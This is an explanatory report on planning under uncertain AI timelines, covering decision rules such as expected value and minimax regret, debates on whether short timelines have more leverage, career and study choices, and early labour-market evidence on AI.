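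### Choosing a date to be ready by

For many preparations, the open question is when to finish. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs a, and each year of being ready too late costs b. Moving the target date a little later saves money at rate a if transformative AI has not yet arrived, and costs money at rate b if it has. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by date t, these effects balance when (1 − F(t))a = F(t)b, which gives:

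F(t) = a/(a + b)

The planner should aim for the date by which the probability of arrival reaches that level. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues derive the equivalent rule for weather by treating each extra unit of protection as a separate yes-or-no decision.

| Cost per year | Probability of arrival by the target date | 80/10/10 | Example forecast | 10/15/75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness costs four times as much | 20% | About June 2027 | End of 2027 | Spring 2033 |
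| Equal costs | 50% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 | About 2048 |
| Earliness costs three times as much | 75% | Summer 2029 | End of 2034 | About 2071 |

Under the example forecast, changing the costs moves the target by seven years without any change in beliefs about AI. All the dates in that column fall before the guess of 3% a year after 2034 applies, so they don't depend on it.

The target is the finish date. If a safety project takes two years and finishing late is four times as bad as finishing early, the example forecast implies that the team should have started at the end of 2025. By January 2027, the best the team can do is start immediately and look for a smaller version that it can finish sooner.

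Planning for the most likely single year, 2027 in the example forecast, makes sense only if every miss is equally bad, whether the plan is off by a month or by 30 years. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) calls that case typically irrelevant to real decisions.

### Comparing three plans

Most planners have more than two options, and the options differ in more than their timing. The table below uses invented scores to show how much good each of three plans would do in each scenario. In the fast scenario, transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029. In the delayed scenario, it arrives from 2030 to 2034. The last column mostly represents a stall but includes every later outcome.

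| Plan | Fast | Delayed | Stall | Expected value, 80/10/10 | Expected value, example forecast | Expected value, 10/15/75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on fast | 10 | 4 | 1 | **8.5** | 6.25 | 2.35 |
| Build for the long run | 1 | 8 | 12 | 2.8 | 5.5 | **10.3** |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |

A plan's expected value is the sum of its scores in each scenario, multiplied by the scenarios' weights. Under the example forecast, betting on the fast scenario gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25. The mixed plan has the highest expected value under these weights, although it is not the best plan in the fast scenario or in a stall. Each bet has the highest expected value under the variant of the forecast that favours it.

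If the other two scenarios are equally likely, betting on the fast scenario is best when its probability is above 60%, building for the long run is best when its probability is below 33%, and the mixed plan is best in between. Without the mixed plan, there would be a single break-even point. Including it creates a wide range where small changes in the forecast don't change which plan is best.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is an example of a mixed approach. It combines "anytime" measures, which developers can apply whenever they become necessary, with research that could take many years but might make AI much safer. The plan treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including some in which very capable AGI arrives before 2030.

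A mixed plan can score worse than a single bet. Suppose a planner puts 45% of their effort into the fast bet and 55% into the long-run plan, and the benefits are proportional to effort. The scores are then about 5, 6.2 and 7, for an expected value of 5.8 under the example forecast, which is worse than betting everything on fast. The mixed plan in the table scores higher on the assumption that either the first part of each effort does the most good or some of the work helps in every scenario. It makes sense to check that one of these is true before choosing a mixed plan.

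### Waiting and keeping options open

Another possibility is to wait for better evidence. Economists who study irreversible decisions have found reasons both to wait and to hurry. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers a policy to cut pollution. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which favours waiting to learn whether the policy is necessary. But damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent, which favours acting before anyone is sure.

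In Pindyck's main model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts randomly, and the government can adopt the policy at any time. It should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times the level that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require, where γ depends on the discount rate and on how unpredictable the harm is. With no upward trend in the harm, a volatility of 20% a year and a discount rate of 4%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the usual level.

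Waiting for news about AI carries a different risk, because transformative AI could arrive during the wait. Suppose someone with the example forecast waits until January 2028 before choosing one of the three plans. There is a 21% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2027, in which case they score only 1. If they learn nothing except that it has not arrived, they will choose the mixed plan, and the expected value of waiting is 5.8. If they learn exactly which scenario is coming, the expected value is 8.1. Starting the mixed plan immediately is worth 7, so waiting is better only if the chance of learning the answer within a year is more than about 52%. Expecting a chance that high seems far too optimistic, although METR's November report shows that a single piece of evidence can move forecasts a long way.

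It is better to start the mixed plan now and change course if the evidence becomes clear. With a 20% chance of learning the answer by January 2028, this strategy is worth about 7.5, assuming that nothing is lost by switching and either bet can still reach its full score. The extra 0.5 is the option value, the benefit of being able to choose after learning more. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two measures of this kind of value, one that economists developed for preserving ecosystems and another for postponing investments.

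Option value depends on how easily a choice can be reversed. A researcher who takes a six-month fellowship can return to their old field, but one who gives up a university place may not get it back. Delay can close options too, because courses stop taking applications, allies make other commitments, and eventually too little time remains to finish a project. Keeping every option open also has a downside, since the mixed plan in the table gives up 3 points in the fast scenario and 5 in a stall.

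When protection is easy to renew or cancel each year, the planner can decide one year at a time. Suppose an organisation pays 1 a year to keep an emergency team ready, and the team would prevent a loss of 10 if transformative AI arrived. The team is worth its cost while the yearly chance of arrival is above 10%. In the example forecast, that chance stays above 10% until the end of 2034, so the organisation should keep the team until then and disband it afterwards, unless new evidence has raised the chance. Under the 10/15/75 variant, the yearly chance never reaches 4%, so the organisation shouldn't form the team.

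### Three ways to choose

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and some people doubt that anyone can give reliable ones for transformative AI. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't agree on how likely they are. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses how to plan under it. The paper cites the philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy is to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

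The main objection is that a plan that looks best under someone's best guess may look terrible under other probabilities the evidence also allows. Betting on fast is worth 8.5 under the 80/10/10 weights, but only 2.35 if the 10/15/75 weights are better. The mixed plan is worth 7 under both, so a planner who can't tell which forecast is right might reasonably give up 1.5 points for that security.

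Minimax regret avoids probabilities altogether. A plan's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best plan for that scenario.

| Plan | Regret if fast | Regret if delayed | Regret if stall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on fast | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Build for the long run | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | 5 | **5** |

The rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the mixed plan. The choice would be the same even if the fast scenario were 98% likely, when betting on fast would have an expected value of about 9.9. The rule can't be right on its own, because it doesn't account for even such strong evidence.

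Adding an option that nobody should take can also change which plan minimax regret selects. If the options include a reckless plan that scores 20 in a stall and zero otherwise, the mixed plan falls 13 points short of the best result in a stall. Building for the long run then becomes the choice, because its largest regret, 9, is the smallest of any plan's. The reckless plan is not selected, because its own largest regret is 10.

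Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, looks for plans that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert selected 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a much larger range, narrowed the analysis to the five factors that mattered most, and measured each policy's regret. They then worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination did better than the tax alone if severe climate damage and certain departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. Such an analysis ends with a search for futures where the preferred policy fails.

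A related rule, robust satisficing, picks the plan that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends it for cases where trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive. If "good enough" means an expected value of at least 6, the mixed plan passes under all three sets of weights, the bet on fast timelines passes under two, and building for the long run passes under one. If the standard is 8, the mixed plan fails under all three sets, while the other two plans each pass under one. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in this literature on how to set the standard.

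They also worry that robustness implicitly brings probabilities back in. Counting how many sets of weights a plan passes under only makes sense if each set deserves a certain importance, and giving them equal importance looks a lot like calling them equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, as a possible reply, that the sets might together describe an uncertain person's beliefs without any one of them being correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and think the objection is harder to answer when a planner counts scenarios directly, because exactly one scenario will happen.

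The case for ignoring probabilities seems weak for AI timelines. Forecasters disagree, but their track records and the evidence from AI companies still make some weights more reasonable than others. Calculating expected values under several sets of weights is more useful, and regret can then show where the preferred plan is most vulnerable. Here, the mixed plan is most vulnerable if progress stalls, where it has a shortfall of 5. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* recommends using an early analysis to look for new options, and a planner might find an inexpensive addition to the mixed plan that would help only in a stall.

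RAND has also proposed a robust approach for the United States. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the country avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep as many long-term options as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy depends less on when AGI arrives than racing would, but it could still fail if AGI arrived before the country had made its AI industry more resilient.

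### Where the numbers mislead

The scores in the payoff table are much less certain than the arithmetic. If building for the long run scored 18 in a stall instead of 12, its expected value under the example forecast would rise from 5.5 to 7, the same as the mixed plan's. Few people can estimate the value of their work ten years ahead to within 50%. A planner should work out how much each score would have to change for another plan to have the highest expected value, and spend most of their time refining the scores where a small change would be enough.

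The rule for choosing a date assumes that ten years of delay are exactly ten times as bad as one. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains that if losses grow with the square of the error, the best date is a statistic called an expectile. Unlike the date by which arrival reaches a fixed probability, an expectile also depends on how far away the outcomes are. Under the example forecast, with lateness still weighted four times as heavily as earliness, the target moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2032. It moves so far because being ready 40 years too early now counts as an extremely large loss, which is probably wrong for preparations that people can abandon after a few years. For an office lease or a yearly salary, the original rule is more realistic.

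Expected value can also hide the risk of ruin. The weather forecasters' rule minimises average costs over many decisions. A town that decides every winter night whether to salt its roads can recover from a bad decision, but most people will plan for transformative AI only once. Stephenson (2025) studies how widely the total losses from forecast-based decisions can vary, as well as their average.

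Suppose the scores in the payoff table represent a household's wealth, and that losing half of it would hurt as much as doubling it would help. Under the 80/10/10 weights, betting on fast is then worth as much as a guaranteed 7.2, slightly more than the mixed plan's 7. Now suppose a stall would leave the household with 0.1 instead of 1. The bet's expected value falls only from 8.5 to 8.4, but the bet is now worth only as much as a guaranteed 5.8. The household should choose the mixed plan, even though it thinks a fast arrival is 80% likely.

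## Whether to give short timelines more weight than their probability

A household deciding how much to save can weight each scenario by its probability alone. People who want to improve how the AI transition goes, such as safety researchers, officials and philanthropists, should also consider how much good a given effort would do if each scenario came true. Forethought calls this leverage.

If a scenario has probability p and leverage L, the expected value of working on it is p × L, so the most likely scenario may not have the highest expected value. Suppose a senior safety researcher accepts the slow 10/15/75 variant of the example forecast. A year of their work does nine units of good if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029, three if it arrives in 2030 to 2034, and one if it arrives later. The expected values are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.75, so the researcher should work on early arrival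 even though they give it only a 10% chance.

None of this makes early arrival more likely, so the researcher should still use 10% when planning their pension. A payoff table that scores how much good each plan would do in each scenario already accounts for leverage, so multiplying those scores by leverage would count it twice.

### Why short timelines might offer more leverage

The most common argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that few people would be ready if transformative AI arrived early. *Timelines to what? A proposal*, a post on the blog Multiplier, credits a version of this argument to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If transformative AI takes longer, many more people, including world leaders, will probably start working on the problem, and existing projects will have more time to succeed, so one extra person will add less.

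Work is also easier to aim at an early arrival, because people can probably already name the companies, techniques and political leaders involved. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a discussion that Kokotajlo started in 2020, includes the related point that some people who worry about safety already work at the projects most likely to succeed soon, whereas a less sympathetic company or a national government might build the technology later.

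AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is probably also more likely on short timelines. Many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones, and these methods work less well when capabilities jump quickly. A higher risk also leaves more room for reduction, since someone can cut a 40% risk by up to 40 percentage points but a 5% risk by only five. But if only a few months remain, hardly anyone outside a few senior positions may be able to reduce the risk at all. Forethought also notes that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human text, and transformative AI that arrives early would probably build on today's methods.

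Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that people may put too little work into scenarios where AI comes soon. Even if those scenarios are fairly unlikely, there will be no time to address them later. Suppose a team of ten thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2029 or the end of 2034. The team has 30 person-years of work before the first date. If that date passes without transformative AI, it has another 50, all of which can go to the later scenario. So even if the team spends its first three years entirely on early arrival, it can still put more work into late arrival if the first date passes.

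That reasoning assumes the later work can wait, but some of it can't. Forethought's examples include reaching school and university students, supporting candidates for state office who might later hold national office, and helping an AI safety field grow in China.

Supporters of short-timelines work also expect it to keep much of its value if AI arrives late, and expect work aimed at long timelines to keep less of its value if AI arrives early. Forethought partly agrees, since work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can move on to other problems. Researchers preparing for a distant date have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

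When an early and a late scenario have similar values of p × L, how well work transfers between them can decide which to aim for. Suppose p × L is 1 for both, and that work aimed at the early scenario does half as much good in the late one as work designed for it, while work aimed at the late scenario does only a fifth as much good in the early one. Aiming early is then worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and aiming late is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

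Short-timelines work varies in how useful it would be if timelines turn out to be long. A better method for detecting deception in AI models could be useful for years, but a detailed plan for one company's current systems might be worthless by 2035. Some short-timelines work could even do harm later. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns against compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments, and against making statements that will look discredited if AI takes longer. A company might also cite short timelines as a reason to build powerful AI before its rivals do.

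### One attempt to put numbers on it

Multiplier begins with a different kind of timeline, the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of those decisions, including how to use AI's abilities to improve civilisation, come after AI reaches a milestone. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by September 2028, and 50% by March 2031. But he places only about 15% of the total importance of these decisions before 2029.

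The post then multiplies each period's share of decision importance by a guess about leverage and rescales the results to total 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Leverage-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post's example of a master's degree in public policy shows the effect. A student would spend 2027 and 2028 on the degree, then have 40% more impact a year until the end of 2036, when the benefit would disappear. With a single arrival date at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it would have equal impact, because five years at 1.4 times the usual impact equal seven years of ordinary work.

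The degree comes out slightly ahead on decision importance. The student gives up the 15 points before 2029 but gains 18, which is 40% of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036. If work before 2029 counts three times as much, the student gives up 45 points for the same gain of 18, and the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact to break even.

The multipliers are very rough. They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they may be "totally wrong". But the example doesn't need a multiplier as high as three, because the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work. The calculation also counts each year's work only towards decisions made in the same period. If research from 2027 can still improve a decision in 2033, the case for starting immediately is stronger.

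### Forethought's reply

Forethought replied in January 2026 with a rough research note, warning that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, but argues that a fair comparison must include what happens if humanity avoids a takeover.

Let P be the probability of avoiding AI takeover, and v the value of the future if that happens, on a scale from 0 for a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is P × v, and there are two ways to raise it:

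- Takeover impact raises P, and is worth ΔP × v.
- Trajectory impact raises v, and is worth P × Δv. Examples are preventing a coup carried out with AI and improving how well a society reasons.

Preventing an AI takeover is therefore worth less if a dictator would rule the world anyway, and improving the future is worth less if AI will probably take over first.

Longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understanding. Effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would grow two to six times over in eight years, and about six to 56 times over in 18 years. New organisations would have time to train staff, and slower progress might leave a long period when people could pay safe, human-level AI systems to do research.

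The growth figures are a weak basis for an 18-year projection. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note, bases them on the number of people involved from 2015 to 2020 and on money committed from 2015 to 2021. It leaves out $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose later collapse shows that a movement can also lose resources. Other people's resources would also grow, so governments and companies might solve more of the problem without help.

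Two contributors, Mia and Will, compared v across timelines by estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that such a future was very unlikely if any of four things went wrong, and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. Each probability is conditional on the world having avoided an AI takeover and the problems in the rows above.

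| Probability | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and combines different values well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
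| **Published value of v** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55% to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. The main risk on short timelines is that a few people seize power during very rapid progress, while on long timelines it is that authoritarian countries, especially China, control more of the future.

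These estimates lead to different advice for different people. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably focus on short timelines if they want to prevent a takeover, because skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, when they could spend large sums more effectively. People who want to improve the future after a takeover is avoided should tentatively focus on long timelines, such as 2045, because P is probably higher then, although it is unclear whether they could raise v by more or by less.

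### How well the estimate holds up

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Recalculating both sets still makes the future worth more on medium timelines than on long ones, by about 60% to 75%, but the top of that range is lower than the published one.

The premises about China matter more. Mia gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that no rival could resist it) on short timelines, 30% on medium and 50% on long ones. If China gains that advantage, Mia puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. If the United States gains it instead, the estimated chance of a coup there is 22% on short timelines, 10% on medium and 7% on long ones.

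If China had the same risk of concentrated power as the United States and Mia's other probabilities stayed the same, medium timelines would still be about 60% better than long ones. But that advantage would disappear if 2045 also had the same probabilities of good values and good reflection as 2035. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the last two rows of the table. Mia calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure about those in the last row.

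Those rows also depend on whether the United States or China leads. Will thinks people with good values are much more likely to have power if the United States leads, but takes seriously Mia's suggestion that state control over information might protect a society from dangerous ideas spread by AI, which would count in favour of a Chinese lead. These are moral and political judgements as much as forecasts, and a reader who makes them differently could reverse the ranking of medium and long timelines.

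The assumption that the United States becomes safer may also be wrong. Ord points out that nobody knows who will be in power by 2035, or what state the country will be in. On Mia's numbers, if the risk of an American coup stayed at 22%, the advantage of medium over short timelines would shrink from about 30% to 19%.

Even the full 30% to 50% is small next to Multiplier's guess that work on short timelines has three times the leverage. If someone could reduce takeover risk three times as much on short timelines, they should focus on those timelines, whichever contributor's estimate is better. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much risk people can remove in each scenario, and Forethought gives arguments about this but no estimate. The note also says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made short timelines look best, and that including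 v matters more than the particular numbers.

There is also less time left to prepare than there was in January 2026. A researcher who read the note then had nearly two years to prepare for automation by the end of 2027, and by January 2027 only one year will remain. A new project can therefore probably remove less risk in that scenario now than it could have then.

### When growing ability favours a later target

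In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd weighs the growth in a person's ability to help against the leverage of AI work, which falls as more people take it up. A student who has just begun university may not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years in government could have 10 or even 100 times as much ability to help. Todd concludes that the best year to aim for is where the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage, which is often a little later than the shortest scenario.

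Strictly, the best year is the one in which the product of probability, ability and leverage is highest, not the one in which two curves cross, because the crossing point depends on the units used to draw them. If all years are equally likely, the best year comes when the percentage growth in ability no longer exceeds the percentage decline in leverage.

Some published guesses imply that falling leverage and growing ability almost exactly cancel out. Multiplier's threefold drop in leverage between the period before 2029 and the years 2029 to 2036 is a fall of roughly 20% a year. A tenfold rise in ability over a decade is a gain of about 26% a year, and 1.26 × 0.8 is about 1. Someone whose ability grows a hundredfold should aim later, and an established expert whose ability is growing slowly should aim earlier.

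The next example applies the senior researcher's leverage scores to a student who accepts the example forecast. The student's ability grows eightfold by the early 2030s and twentyfold by the late scenario.

| | By the end of 2029 | 2030–34 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Leverage at the student's current ability | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Growth in ability | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Expected value | 4.5 | **6.0** | 5.0 |

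The student should prepare for the middle scenario, even though early arrival is twice as likely. The senior researcher, whose forecast was much slower, made the opposite choice. For the student, preparing for the middle scenario is better than preparing for the early one only if their ability grows more than sixfold by the early 2030s, or more than 24-fold under the 80/10/10 variant.

Falling leverage also makes training harder to justify. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd calculates that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost year in roughly four or five years. This assumes that each year's effort is equally valuable. If its value falls by 20% a year, the gains never add up to more than 0.8 of the lost year, and the training would have to raise productivity by at least 25% to break even. Todd notes that many people can gain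 much more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord made a similar case for investing early in new skills, growth and choosing the right direction. He recommended more of this work over the following decade. That decade is over, and such investments now have less time to pay off.

### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

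In his essay, Ord accepts that people should give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability, because the world will be least prepared for it. He calls this hedging and wants governments, academics and civil society to do more of it. He worries that people already working on the AI transition may have gone further and bet on early arrival, leaving too little effort for other scenarios. In *Propose a debate topic*, a January 2026 discussion, he suggested debating whether effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines.

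Whether to hedge across scenarios or bet on one depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. If every extra person did the same amount of good, everyone should work on the scenario with the highest p × L. More realistically, the first few people in a neglected area each achieve more than the hundredth. If each doubling of the workforce on a scenario adds the same amount of good, multiplied by that scenario's p × L, then the best division of people is in proportion to p × L.

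If we use Multiplier's leverage-weighted shares for p × L, 44% of people should work on the period before 2029. If 70% already do, the next person would achieve about three times as much by working on the later periods instead, with effort divided among them in proportion to their weights. A community can therefore be right to give short timelines a large multiplier even when its next recruit would achieve more by working on longer ones. This calculation requires L to exclude how crowded each area already is within the community, because the number of people already accounts for that.

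In Wiblin's (2026) interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends specialisation, so that someone is working on each plausible timeframe but individuals don't have to cover them all. In his volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption this year, and earthworks to divert the lava if there is time to build them, but different people can work on each.

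Ord also objects to the advice that everyone should choose work with quick results. The risk that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but the project would still be the better choice if it otherwise had 10 times the impact of quicker work. Its founders might feel foolish if AI arrived in the fourth year, but that wouldn't show they had chosen badly. The timeframe can still matter a great deal. There would be little point in starting a European alternative to the American AI projects with two years left, but with ten years it could be among the most important things to build.

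Some of this dispute is about how people currently divide their effort. Ord isn't sure whether the AI safety community is overcommitted to short timelines, because it is hard to see everyone's work. Multiplier suggests that the field's current division may already be fairly close to the one the paper's numbers imply.

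## Planning a career, study and savings

People planning their own lives can use the same weighted scenarios as researchers, but their income, health and families are also at stake. This section uses three invented people as examples, all making decisions in January 2027: a first-year student who might leave university for AI work, a government official with 15 years' experience, and a 45-year-old accountant who hopes to retire at the end of 2046. The calculations illustrate a way of reasoning and are not personal financial advice.

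### The student: sprint or invest

The student wants to help make AI safe and expects to graduate in mid-2030. Under the example forecast, which gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, there is a 47% chance that it will not have arrived by graduation.

| Option | When it pays off | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave and look for AI work | In 3 to 12 months, if someone offers a job | Many universities hold a place for a year, but returning gets harder after that |
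| Stay and finish the degree | From 2030, with the most influence years later | The student can still leave at any time |
| Stay, and do AI work in summers and spare time | Within a summer | Almost everything |

To compare the first two, suppose that timelines are either short or medium. Leaving now does 5 units of good on short timelines but only 2 on medium ones, because the student never builds deep skills. Staying does 50 units of good on medium timelines but none on short ones, because the world changes before the student can use those skills. If the two timelines are equally likely, the expected value is 3.5 units for leaving and 25 for staying.

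If p is the probability of a short timeline, the sprint is better when:

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

This is true only when p is above 48/53, or about 91%. On these numbers, even someone with the fast 80/10/10 forecast should stay at university.

This result depends almost entirely on the value of 50 for investing on medium timelines, though. If that value is 10, the threshold falls to 62%. If the sprint is also worth 20 on short timelines, the threshold falls to 29%. The table also includes the third option, assuming it does half as much good as the sprint on short timelines and 90% as much as investing on medium ones. The last three columns give expected values when p is 50%.

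| Sprint pays (short / medium) | Investing pays (short / medium) | Sprint beats investing above | Sprint | Invest | Study plus AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 2 | 0 / 50 | 91% | 3.5 | **25** | 23.75 |
| 5 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 62% | 3.5 | 5 | **5.75** |
| 20 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 29% | **11** | 5 | 9.5 |

For many students, 50 is probably too high. Todd's estimate that ten years in government could multiply someone's ability to help by 10 or even 100 compares the same person at two stages of a career. A student who leaves at 19 also gains experience, and would hardly be a beginner after eight years of AI work. But 20 may also be too high for the sprint, because it assumes the student finds a good job. If the chance of that is only 50%, and the sprint is worth nothing otherwise, the threshold in the last row rises from 29% to 47%.

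The student can learn more about these payoffs by applying for jobs than by reading more forecasts. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people usually take a short course on the main problems and organisations, choose a broad type of role, and ask staff at places they like what would best position them to be hired in three months. Then they apply for jobs and for fellowships, which last from three months to two years, and use any spare time to produce work they can show employers. Many of these jobs have many applicants per place, so an offer is real evidence that the sprint would be worthwhile.

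A sensible plan is to stay enrolled, take the introductory course this term and apply for fellowships in summer 2027. If a good offer arrives, the student can take a year's leave rather than withdraw. If none does, the student will have spent some weekends on applications and can use the rest of the degree to build a skill that AI organisations need. For a student who sees an 80% chance of a short timeline, leaving has the highest expected value in the second and third rows of the table, so that student should be more willing to accept an offer during term.

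Investing can mean studying something other than AI. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy and worked on evidence-based policy before moving into AI ethics. She later headed the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She could change direction because her earlier skills transferred, though Todd chose her as an example after she had succeeded.

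### The established official or manager

An official with 15 years' experience has already invested in their career. Todd thinks that people in this position can concentrate on short timelines because their ability to help is no longer growing quickly. Their main question is how much time a move would take.

Suppose work counts only if it is done in the next five years and before transformative AI arrives. The table shows how many times more useful the new work would have to be than the present job to make up for the time lost in switching.

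| Option | Time lost | 80/10/10 | Example forecast | 10/15/75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment or new job in AI policy | 3 months | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Full-time degree | 2 years | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The official can accept a much more useful job without precise timelines, because a three-month gap matters little under any of these forecasts. A two-year degree is a much harder choice, and it looks even worse if early work also has more impact.

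A person's current job may also be worth more than it seems. An official who can already influence budgets, procurement or draft laws could take responsibility for AI within weeks, and drop it if that proved a mistake. If they resigned, their successor might care less about AI. A secondment usually comes with a right to return, whereas someone who resigns may lose seniority and pension rights.

So the official should first ask for AI work in the current post, accept a secondment if one comes up, and resign only for a job that is clearly better. A manager in business could do much the same. In surveys by 80,000 Hours, many organisations working on these problems said they were short of people for management, hiring and accounts. Todd thinks people can move into such jobs in a couple of months, even with no background in AI.

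### What happens to a job when AI does part of it

The accountant mostly wants to know whether the job will last, and isn't trying to influence AI. Todd argues that partial automation often raises wages and employment, and gives radiologists as an example. AI has been good at reading medical images for years, yet by his account radiologists' employment has risen and their average pay in the United States is around $500,000. They spend only about a third of their time on images, and the rest on tasks like talking to patients and colleagues or deciding whether to trust a scan. If AI halved the time spent on images, a radiologist could handle 20% more cases, and a hospital might want more radiologists.

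Whether it hires more depends on demand. Suppose AI takes over a fraction a of the work in a job, labour is the only cost, and the price of the service falls in line with it. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by about ε%, each unit needs (1 − a) times as much labour, and demand grows by a factor of (1 − a)^(−ε). Employment therefore changes by a factor of:

(1 − a)^(1−ε)

If AI does a third of the work, employment rises by 22% when ε is 1.5 and falls by 18% when ε is 0.5. Todd puts software and luxury travel in the high-ε group. He puts accounting in the low-ε group, because most people need their accounts done only once a year, however cheap accounting gets.

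While ε stays above 1, employment keeps growing until AI can do everything, then drops to zero. Todd finds a similar pattern in an economic model from Epoch AI, in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to all of them in the early 2030s. In the model, human wages rise about tenfold, then crash several years after full automation. If 1% of tasks always need a person, wages never crash. Todd is unsure which outcome is more likely, since the AI economy might outbid people for energy and other scarce resources.

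Bank tellers went through both phases. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches so much cheaper that banks opened many more, and teller employment rose for another 20 years. Then customers switched to banking on their phones, and teller employment fell. The second phase could come much sooner with AI. If the share of a job that AI can do grows eightfold a year, it goes from 0.5% to 4% to 32%, and a year later AI can do practically the whole job. Employment figures from the second year, when the share is 4%, would show almost no effect.

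### The labour market so far

The best evidence of harm concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping someone do it.

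The researchers updated the study in August 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026; roughly, "Young people's predicament is more than a harder job search") reports that the gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widespread, and some national surveys show a smaller gap. The researchers also did not find job losses across the whole economy.

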